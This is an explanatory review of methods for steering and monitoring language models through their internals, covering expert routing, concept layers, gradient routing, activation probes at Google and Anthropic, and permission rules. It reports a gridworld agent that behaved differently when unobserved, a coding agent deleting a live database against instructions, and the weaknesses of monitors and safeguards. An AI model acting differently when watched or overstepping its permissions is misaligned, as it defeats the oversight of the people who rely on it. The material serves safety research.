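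In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They had an AI model label hundreds of experts in three open models, using the passages where each expert changed the residual stream most. A scoring model then used the labels to predict which passages an expert was active on, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. In OLMoE's late layers, the words that experts promote looked far more specialised when the researchers divided the vocabulary into 5,000 groups than into 10, though finer groups tend to show larger differences anyway.

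Herbst and colleagues tested the labels further by writing new sentences in which a labelled expert should promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so being in the top eight means only that the expert ran. The researchers warn against trusting short labels too much.

Experts do respond to more than the token itself. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model, the experts chosen for "bank" after "muddy river" were 86 per cent different from those chosen after "The central". But evidence from larger models still suggests that experts fit a task like "continue a street address" better than a rule like "do not send a customer's home address to a supplier". Suppressing an address expert in the office assistant could easily make it worse at handling office addresses too.

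### What the router does not control

Shared experts run on every token, and neither SteerMoE nor MASCing changes them. If a shared expert is responsible for a behaviour, editing the router can affect that behaviour only indirectly. The multi-turn defence still worked on two models with shared experts in te Lintelo and colleagues' tests. With the mask, DeepSeek-MoE withstood 84.8 per cent of the conversations and Qwen1.5-MoE withstood 87.2 per cent.

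The router also doesn't control attention, which could carry an address from a customer's record into a letter no matter which experts run. A router can only choose among abilities that the experts already have, so no mask will produce a safe response if none of the experts has learned to respond safely.

The same switches can also weaken a model's safeguards. This is a particular concern for designs like the one in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), where safety comes from the router rather than the experts.

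## Building named concepts in during training

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, nobody decides in advance what each expert is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. The same is true of directions, neurons and the features of an ordinary SAE. Some researchers think the concepts should be chosen first. A developer who already knows which concepts she will want to control can reserve a place for each one and train the model, or a dictionary attached to it, to use that place.

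### Concept bottlenecks and their leaks

The idea has a history in image classification. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers with two stages. The first turns a picture into a list of named concepts, and the second computes the answer from that list alone:

concepts = *g*(picture)

answer = *f*(concepts)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the first stage missed a bone spur, she can correct that one value, and the second stage recomputes the grade. These models were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers, but their training pictures needed labels for the concepts as well as the answer.

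Correcting a concept's value works as intended only if the value carries no other information. Suppose a bird classifier has a unit for black wings, and its training pictures include crows and ravens. If the two stages train together, the first may learn to output 0.90 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is concept leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Someone who corrects 0.90 to 1 for a crow, meaning only to confirm that its wings are black, also pushes the answer towards "raven".

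Rounding every value to 0 or 1 closes most of this channel. But accuracy falls if the named concepts don't contain enough information for the task, unless the designer adds unnamed units to supply what is missing. The language-model versions of this idea all have such unnamed capacity.

### Reserved slots in a dictionary

A bottleneck changes the model itself, which is hard at large scale. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and reserves places for named concepts in an SAE attached to one of its layers.

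1. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, on invented biographies of 1,000 people and on questions about them. Each question asked for one of six things: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer or city of work. They then froze the model.
2. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question and trained an SAE to rebuild these activations, without using labels, for 50 passes through the data. The SAE had 100,000 free features and six reserved slots.
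3. They trained it for another 100 passes with labels, which tied each slot to one of the six relations.

The second round of training adds several terms to the ordinary SAE loss. The binding term applies a softmax to the six slots and penalises the SAE when the right slot's share is small:

binding loss = −log(share of the right slot)

If the right slot is at 3 and the others are at 0, its share is 80 per cent and the loss is 0.22. If the right slot and one wrong slot are both at 1, the right slot's share is 29 per cent and the loss is 1.24. Another term penalizes correlation between the free features and the slots, so that information about the relation does not end up in both places. A third term trains a small network to predict the answer to the question from the six slots alone.

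The method worked best in the middle of the model. At layer 6, the right slot was the most active one for every training question and for 91.2 per cent of questions with unfamiliar phrasing. At layer 0, the figure for unfamiliar phrasing was 16.5 per cent, about the same as guessing among six slots. In an SAE without the labelled stage, each relation was spread over hundreds or thousands of features.

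To test whether the slots control the model's answers, the researchers asked about one relation while adding the writing direction of another relation's slot to the activation. When they asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and added the birth-date direction, the model answered with his date of birth. At layer 6, the model gave exactly the right answer for the added relation 54 per cent of the time at strength 1, 85 per cent at strength 2, and 23 per cent at strength 10.

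Most failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer, such as a wrong university when the swap was towards "university". This was true of 115 of the 154 failures at a strength of 2, and 636 of the 766 at a strength of 10. For example, a question about Jesse Kian Tate's college, swapped to "major", produced "Geography" when the correct major was Physical Therapy. The slot's direction is the same for everybody, so it can only determine what kind of fact the model gives. The information about the person has to come from the rest of the activation, and a very large push probably overwhelms it.

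The term that predicts answers from the slots encourages leakage. A slot named "university" should register only that the question is about a university. But six numbers can help identify *which* university only if their exact values depend on the person, so this term trains the slots to carry more information than their names indicate. The swaps avoid this problem because they use fixed directions, but someone monitoring the slots' values could misread them.

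The experiment was also easy in other ways. The questions covered six distinct relations, each question needed only one fact, and the model had just been trained on those facts. The labelled questions could also be used to compute six difference-of-means vectors, which would be a stronger baseline than an SAE trained without labels. The office assistant would need one slot for customers' home addresses and another for recipients outside the firm, and messages are rarely as easy to sort as questions about birthdays and employers.

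### A model with a concept layer

*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, describes the most ambitious attempt to build named concepts into a language model. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked positions. Its concept layer splits the model's internal vector into three parts: about 33,000 named concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 more that the model learned on its own, and a residual for everything else. Extra training losses push information through the concepts rather than the residual.

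The path from this layer to the token scores is linear, so each score is an exact sum:

score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of other concepts + contribution of the residual

Suppose "Street" has a score of 4, of which 3 comes from a named concept for postal addresses, 0.6 from the unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the residual. Setting the address concept to zero lowers the score to 1. In a standard model, a change at a middle layer passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the scores, so its effect cannot be calculated by simple subtraction.

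*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes steering Steerling-8B by adding a concept's vector only at positions that are still masked, so the effect weakens as the text fills in. Without steering, the model continued a prompt about "things to know before you start" with advice on installing computer games. Adding a concept redirects such a neutral prompt to another subject, such as landlord and tenant law. In a test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, scored by another language model, steering raised the average score for the presence of the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371, a loss of 16 per cent.

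Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) combined two interventions to make the model safer. One suppressed the concepts active during a harmful answer, and the other replaced the prompt's concept pattern with that of the sentence "I cannot help with that". Together they lowered the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response from 80 to 29 per cent. This was better than the result of fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a different one, from the Llama family, so the results aren't directly comparable. The test also used only harmful prompts. Copying the refusal pattern over a harmless question would presumably produce a refusal too, so a developer would need another way to decide when to use it.

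It is hard to tell how much the concept layer reduces capability. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on average across seven benchmarks, with less training compute, and that it comes close to models trained with two to ten times as much. But Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B date from 2023, and they differ from Steerling-8B in data and design as well as in the concept layer. Measuring the layer's effect would require a comparison with a model that is identical except that it lacks the layer.

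The steering, safety and benchmark results all come from the company's own posts. It has released the weights and code, so outsiders can test the results.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's internals to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The linear path partly answers this, because a concept's value affects the output by construction. The company adds that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer, and that removing the residual hardly changes performance on several benchmarks. But the 84 per cent includes the unnamed concepts. An exact sum also shows how much each concept contributes but not whether its name describes that contribution, so a named concept could leak, as the unit for black wings did.

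### Confining what the model learns

A developer can also decide which weights learn from which texts. For each text, training normally computes a gradient, which gives the direction each weight should change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask as it travels back through the network. The gradient passes where the mask is 1, and where the mask is 0 the text does not change the weights behind it. The mask does not affect how the model reads the text.

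In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every number in the residual stream except the first. After training, the first number was strongly tied to "California", and the researchers could make the model write about the state by adding to it, whereas an ordinary steering vector has to set all the numbers.

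The tokens most closely aligned with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had never routed those words. They call this effect absorption. Once a region of the network has learned something useful for a topic, the model uses it on related texts too, so other regions are less likely to learn the same thing. Absorption is routing's main advantage over deleting unwanted data, because a filter does nothing about the texts it misses. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories in a collection of children's stories, routing and then deleting the routed neurons removed more of the topic than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

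The method was less selective in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, where they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the routed region raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on dangerous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage became selective only after brief retraining on ordinary text. After that, even with further training on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology texts, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

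Routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid. Only some episodes had a reward that distinguished between the two, and the agent could tell when a square was under observation. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to head for nearby ghosts when not. With routing, reaching observed diamonds trained one expert, and reaching observed ghosts trained another. The researchers then used the diamond expert alone. With 5 per cent of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation.

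### Two successors

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask to the weight updates, which disturbs the rest of the model less. Texts labelled as belonging to the unwanted topic update only a reserved set of weights. For some texts labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining texts train the model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

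In one experiment, researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, having reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for it. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more compute for the same general performance. Relearning biology to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data took 350 steps of further training, as many as after strict filtering, compared with only 50 after a standard method of unlearning applied once training was complete.

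They also measured how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved weights when labels are missing. One bilingual model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved weights were removed, it performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent as many. This share was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

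Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, want to serve different users with different abilities from one model. Their method, GRAM, puts several small MLP modules beside the main one in each layer, one module for each sensitive subject:

output = main MLP(*x*) + the modules that are switched on(*x*)

This method resembles a mixture of experts, except that labels on the training data, rather than a learned router, determine which module is used. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns and the rest of the model learns only some of the time. Letting the rest learn more often improves the model's performance on virology but weakens the separation. Training on general text sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

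A model's knowledge of a subject is measured as the share of ordinary training that would reach the same loss. In a small model of children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with the module for that subject on. With the module for deadlines off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on such stories. Some knowledge of a subject remains after its module is removed because other texts teach much of what the subject requires. GRAM comes close to what filtering the training data would achieve, with one training run instead of five.

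The researchers separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp into different modules of an 800-million-parameter model, and could switch on several modules together without degrading performance. The gap between what a model knew with and without a module widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They tested relearning with about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the missing ability.

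Removing knowledge from the model would not be enough for the office assistant, because the customer's home address is in a record the assistant can read. The model can copy the address from there without having learned it in training. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be similarly vulnerable when someone supplies dangerous information in the prompt. Routing is therefore better suited to restricting what a model learns in training than to restricting who it shares information with.

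### Concepts that nobody listed

All these methods require someone to name the concepts, or at least label data, before the relevant training starts. The developer of the assistant might reserve a slot for home addresses and discover a year later that she also needs one for the dates when a customer is away. If she had used AlignSAE, she could train just a new dictionary, because the language model stays frozen, but with a concept layer or routed weights she might have to retrain the model.

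Absorption allows the list to be shorter, since labelling a few words can also capture related knowledge. But the model's training determines what counts as related. If a developer turned down the number for California, she might also change what the model writes about Oregon, even though her specification never mentioned it.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes another way to deal with an incomplete list of concepts. The company found thousands of concepts that the model had formed without labels, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. This makes an incomplete list less of a problem, but it requires searching a finished model, which reserved places were supposed to avoid.

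Anything without a reserved place goes into the free features, the residual or the main weights, and part of a listed concept can end up there too. For example, AlignSAE's correlation penalty removes only linear relationships between the slots and the free features, so the free features could still encode a slot's concept in some other form. A developer who sets a slot to zero therefore has to check whether the concept is gone.

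Building concepts in during training is not known to work in the largest models. The biggest examples here have 5 and 8 billion parameters, and a developer who reserves the wrong places in a frontier model could waste a very expensive training run. Counterfactual reflection training avoids that risk by changing a finished model, but it doesn't give the developer a setting she can adjust. Roland and colleagues can still argue for building concepts in, since separation improves with scale and training a separate frontier model for each group of users is expensive. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

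## Using internal readings to trigger outside action

Most of the methods described so far change what a model computes. Some researchers and companies think it is safer to only read an internal feature and use ordinary software to determine what happens next. A probe reads the activations without changing them, so it cannot make the model's writing worse or push it into another language. A false alarm only delays a message, and an engineer can find it in a log. It is also easier to find a direction that works for reading than one that works for steering, since a direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly.

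This approach also works when the office assistant copies an address straight from a customer's record, a case the other methods do not handle. Software can block the outgoing message regardless of how the address got into it.

### Holding a message

The assistant sends email through a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, here the recipient and the text. The model only writes the request and separate software carries it out, so a hook can act between the two steps.

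1. While the model drafts the call, the software records the activation at one layer for each token.
2. A probe turns each activation *x* into a score, *s* = *w* · *x* + *b*, and the software combines the scores of neighbouring tokens.
3. It converts the result into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)).
4. If *p* is above a threshold that the developer chose on separate examples, the hook holds the call.

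Suppose *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −3. An activation of (3, 1) has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would stop the message. An activation of (1, 1) has a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12, so it would send the message.

The hook can then block the message, show it to an employee, or pass it to a stronger check, such as a second language model that reads the draft. It can also have the assistant rewrite the message without the address, which fits the specification best. The probe doesn't have to identify the recipient, because the hook can get the recipient's email address from the call and check whether it belongs to the firm.

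### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of outgoing messages contain a home address. The probe detects 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the others. Of 10,000 messages, 100 contain an address and 9,900 do not:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

share of alarms that are correct = 95 / (95 + 198) = 32 per cent

About two in three held messages are harmless, and five addresses still go out. If only one message in 1,000 contained an address, fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

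Sending every alarm to an employee could fail even with a good probe. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) warns that many agents together produce more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve them anyway.

A second automatic check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the probe's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 4 of the 198 false ones, so 96 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, ten addresses would go out instead of five. The improvement would be smaller if both checks wrongly flag office addresses.

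### Probes at Google and Anthropic

Both companies have built systems of this kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, and it missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts. If 10 consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. The probe the team selected computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, which in this example is 5. It missed only 3 per cent of the same attacks. Relying on the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long text has more chances to produce a high score by mistake.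 One design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts.

The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and 6.7 per cent of legitimate security questions. It missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to classify the prompts. But the probe's miss rate varied more across five kinds of attack, from 2 to 42 per cent, compared with 6 to 21 per cent for Flash.

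Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The researchers also combined the probe with Flash. They trusted the probe when its score fell below a low threshold or above a high one, and asked Flash about the cases in between, roughly 8 per cent of the total. This gave a lower error rate than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, although the margins of error were wide.

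These error rates depend on the thresholds, which the team chose by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A firm that must not leak addresses might count a missed leak more than a false alarm.

Google's probe reads only the prompt. Anthropic's system also follows the answer as the model writes it, which is closer to what the office assistant needs, because the address appears in the draft. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built the system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers, and a running average keeps a single odd token from triggering it. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

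final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each alarm leads only to another check. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent, so false alarms affected at most one exchange in 2,000. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight of their target questions.

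The combination worked partly because the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes. Two text classifiers agreed more closely, and pairing them helped less.

### Using one direction to switch on another

Conditional steering uses the same kind of trigger but puts the action back inside the model. It first tests whether a prompt needs steering, as Im and Li's results suggest it should. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with two directions. A condition vector *c* represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector *v* produces a response, such as refusal:

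new activation = old activation + switch × strength × *v*

The switch is 1 if the activation is close enough in angle to the line along *c*, and 0 otherwise. To measure this, the method projects the activation onto *c* and takes the cosine of the angle between the activation and its projection. If *c* is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a cosine of 0.6. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the model adds *v*. The activation (1, 4) has a cosine of 0.24, so nothing changes. A search over training examples picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the switch turns on above or below the threshold.

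When the refusal vector was added only under the condition, a Qwen 1.5 chat model's refusals rose from 45.8 to 90.7 per cent on harmful prompts, but only from 0 to 2.2 per cent on harmless ones. Adding the vector without the condition made models refuse harmless prompts as well. But the harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions from a different dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how the method handles harmless requests that sound alarming.

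A developer can combine several conditions with "or", and can also reverse a condition so that the model refuses everything outside a subject. Reversal worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest, such as hate speech, than for less distinct ones, such as legal opinions. The office assistant may have a similar problem, since a message with a customer's home address looks much like one with an office address.

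Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, apply conditional steering to tool calls in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. If one detector predicts an unnecessary call, the method adds a direction that discourages calling a tool. If another predicts that the model will skip a needed call, the method adds a direction that encourages one. Otherwise it adds nothing. Averaged over the six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1 to 2.6 per cent, and the share of needed calls that the models got right rose from 68.9 to 83.1 per cent. Steering on every prompt had a much worse trade-off. In the largest model, it cut the share of needed calls that the model got right from 76.7 to 58.1 per cent.

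Choosing when to act mattered more than the exact direction, at least in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The full method reduced the model's unnecessary calls from 27.1 to 3.4 per cent. They still fell to 5.6 per cent when the direction was random, but only to 24.3 per cent when the detectors' decisions were shuffled among prompts.

The detectors' task was fairly easy, because the researchers built them from prompts on which the model had failed in all eight attempts or in none. Their accuracy also depends on where in the text they take their reading. When the same Qwen3 model reasoned before acting, a detector at the end of the prompt was nearly useless for predicting unnecessary calls, with an average precision of 0.08 out of 1. A detector at the end of the reasoning reached 0.68, presumably because the model decides whether to make a call while it reasons.

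A model with many tools might also replace one wrong call with another. According to *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), earlier tests of steering for tool use covered only yes-or-no decisions and swaps between two tools.

### Errors that can be read but not steered

Ke and colleagues also studied calls to the right tool with the wrong arguments. Their detectors used the activations over a finished call, and ranked a random wrong call above a random correct one 86 to 90 per cent of the time. But steering neither increased nor reduced how often the model made such mistakes. They therefore leave these errors to a check that happens before the call runs and can block the call, flag it or have the model rewrite it. This result is the strongest evidence for acting outside the model. It also applies to the office assistant, whose mistake would be a wrong argument in an otherwise legitimate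 call to send an email.

It is less clear how well such a check works. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes a small classifier trained on last-layer activations at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. The classifier judged 86 per cent of calls correctly for one open model and 73 and 74 per cent for two others. Asking the model the same thing several times and comparing its answers was right 94 to 95 per cent of the time, but the paper estimates that this takes five times as much computing.

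Accuracy is also a misleading measure when errors are rare. The results for repeated questioning imply that about 11 per cent of one model's calls were wrong. If the classifier faced the same mix of right and wrong calls, software that never raised an alarm would have been right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the classifier.

### Plain probes or catalogued features?

A developer can train a probe on raw activations or on the feature values of an SAE. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAE-based probes did worse than linear probes on raw activations at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

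The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment was not a fair test of SAEs, because even a perfect catalogue might not produce probes that work better on new kinds of text. He would rather test what happens when a person uses the features' meanings to decide which ones a probe may rely on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Later evidence supports this reply. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

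A developer with good labelled examples should therefore start with a plain probe. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where the examples cannot isolate the concept, such as when every home address appears in a message about a delivery. In those cases, a catalogue of features would let the developer exclude the delivery features from the probe, if the features are labelled correctly.

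### Rules that need no reading

Some specifications can be enforced without interpreting the model or its text. A permission system checks each proposed tool call against written rules and allows it, denies it or asks a person. It might let an assistant read the calendar, ask before the assistant sends a file outside the firm, and never let it delete a customer record. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that separates the model's proposal from the permission to carry it out and records the decisions for later inspection, but does not claim that the software guarantees safety.

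Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, argues that developers too often put such rules in the prompt instead. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because nothing stops the model if it doesn't comply. In one of her examples, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Access controls on the database could have prevented that. She objects to leaving a precise rule to a model when ordinary software could enforce it, but not to using prompts as guidance or model-based methods for vague aims. For example, nobody can write an exact test for flattery, so a trained classifier or steering may be the best option available.

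Ordinary permissions usually apply to one call at a time, which is too narrow for some rules. Reading a customer record is harmless, and so is emailing a supplier, but doing both could leak a customer's address. Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that also depend on the agent's earlier steps. The firm could require approval for any outside email after the assistant has opened a customer record. This would hold back an email containing an address, however the address was worded, but it would also delay many harmless emails.

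The office assistant's possible rules show where exact checks stop working:

| Specification | What ordinary software can check |
|---|---|
| Send nothing outside the firm | All of it, from the recipient's address |
| Send nothing outside after opening a customer record | All of it, from the log of earlier calls |
| Send no address that is in the customer database | Exact copies and simple variants |
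| Send nothing that would lead a stranger to a customer's door | Very little, because the text might describe the house |
| Do not flatter customers | Almost nothing |

The last two need a reading of meaning, and so do reworded addresses in the third. A strict gate that relies on a probe inherits the probe's errors, so if the probe misses 5 per cent of forbidden actions, the gate will let that 5 per cent through. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) simulated a purchasing agent whose calls had to pass a strict gate. When the tests for forbidden actions were exact, the agent committed no serious violations in 50 runs. When the tests were made less accurate, violations reappeared in line with the errors.

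Instead of using a probe, a firm could have a second language model read every outgoing draft for meaning. It may have no other choice if it rents a closed model, because it can't see the activations. For a few thousand emails a day, the extra cost would probably be small. Probes have a clearer advantage when a system handles as much traffic as Gemini or Claude, or when they serve as an additional check that makes different mistakes from the second model.

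Exact rules can also make a probe's alarms more likely to be correct. Suppose the assistant wrote 1,000 messages after opening a customer record, and these include all 100 messages that contain a home address. If the hook uses the log to run the probe only on those 1,000, the probe still catches 95 of the 100 but raises 18 false alarms instead of 198. The share of its alarms that are correct rises from 32 to 84 per cent.

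## Does a feature's label predict what it does?

A label usually describes the texts on which a feature is active, because the model that writes it sees only those texts. But a developer who wants control needs to know how changing the feature affects the output.

A developer may not be able to predict a feature's effect even from an accurate label. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", adding the best probe for "cat" to a text also made it less happy. Similarly, a direction that detects home addresses well may do so partly by giving talk of deliveries a negative weight. A developer who subtracts this direction to keep addresses out of a letter would then also add talk of deliveries, which she would have no reason to expect from the label "home address".

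### Features that respond and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often one SAE feature does both jobs. To see which words a feature promotes, they multiplied its writing direction by the unembedding matrix and kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up sharply after the words "In my experience," and looked at the best-placed token from the list:

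output score = change in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

One study scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, but turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as though it had just written "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero but promoted "hair", and at the right strength the model wrote about a girl with messy hair. Even features with two high scores often promoted a word's usual neighbour. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses". A feature active on street names might likewise push the office assistant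 to write what usually follows a street name, such as a postcode.

Arad and colleagues then discarded features with output scores below 0.1 and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The two- to threefold improvement that the paper highlights is relative to lower scores reported by the benchmark's creators. Filtering also removes concepts whose features score below 0.1, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to steer for one of those concepts.

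Choosing features by statistics instead of labels has the same problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

If labels predicted effects well, SAEs with more interpretable features should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a judge model describe a feature and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench.

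The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs from this set also steers better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and indistinguishable from zero among the densest.

Wang and colleagues next selected features without using labels. They turned up each feature, measured the change in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens, and kept the features that changed it most in either direction. This improved steering by about 52 per cent compared with selecting features by output score. With these features, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero.

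These correlations suggest that a developer choosing between two SAEs can learn little about steering from the quality of their labels. Because the correlations compare whole SAEs, they don't settle whether a clearly described feature is a better choice than a vaguely described one in the same SAE. A 2026 rebuttal found that features with well-matched labels were causal.

### One label, several effects

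Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test covers only one cell of a larger grid. The grid's columns are steering strengths, and its rows are the feature alone, the feature with others, and random directions that disturb the activations equally.

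Researchers steered a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but..." and was therefore labelled "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about itself, 12 times each. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers contained a disclaimer. Subtracting the feature at a strength of 1,000 cut this to 3.1 per cent, as expected from the label. But adding it at a strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of the residual stream, also cut disclaimers, to 34.4 per cent. The model started to write like a contemplative philosopher ("I am deep in contemplation and introspection").

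Most of this philosophical text was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, although the usual check for broken output flagged none of the 96. A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting it lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share in which the model called itself "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. About 89 per cent of the steered answers were free of heavy repetition, and their vocabulary was as varied as that of unsteered text.

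It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent case. But in that model, pushes large enough to change the style usually also damaged the text, which would hide a switch.

Labels for single features also failed to predict what happened when the researchers changed several at once. They tested three Qwen features labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder", none of which suggests a link to recipes. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 answers over six prompts. Equally disruptive random directions produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other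 sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways.

### Features that track a number

A feature can also track a symbol for a concept, such as a number in the prompt, without affecting the concept itself. One developer fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on answers written to match personality scores in the system prompt, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several SAE features had correlations of around 0.9 with the scores, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality.

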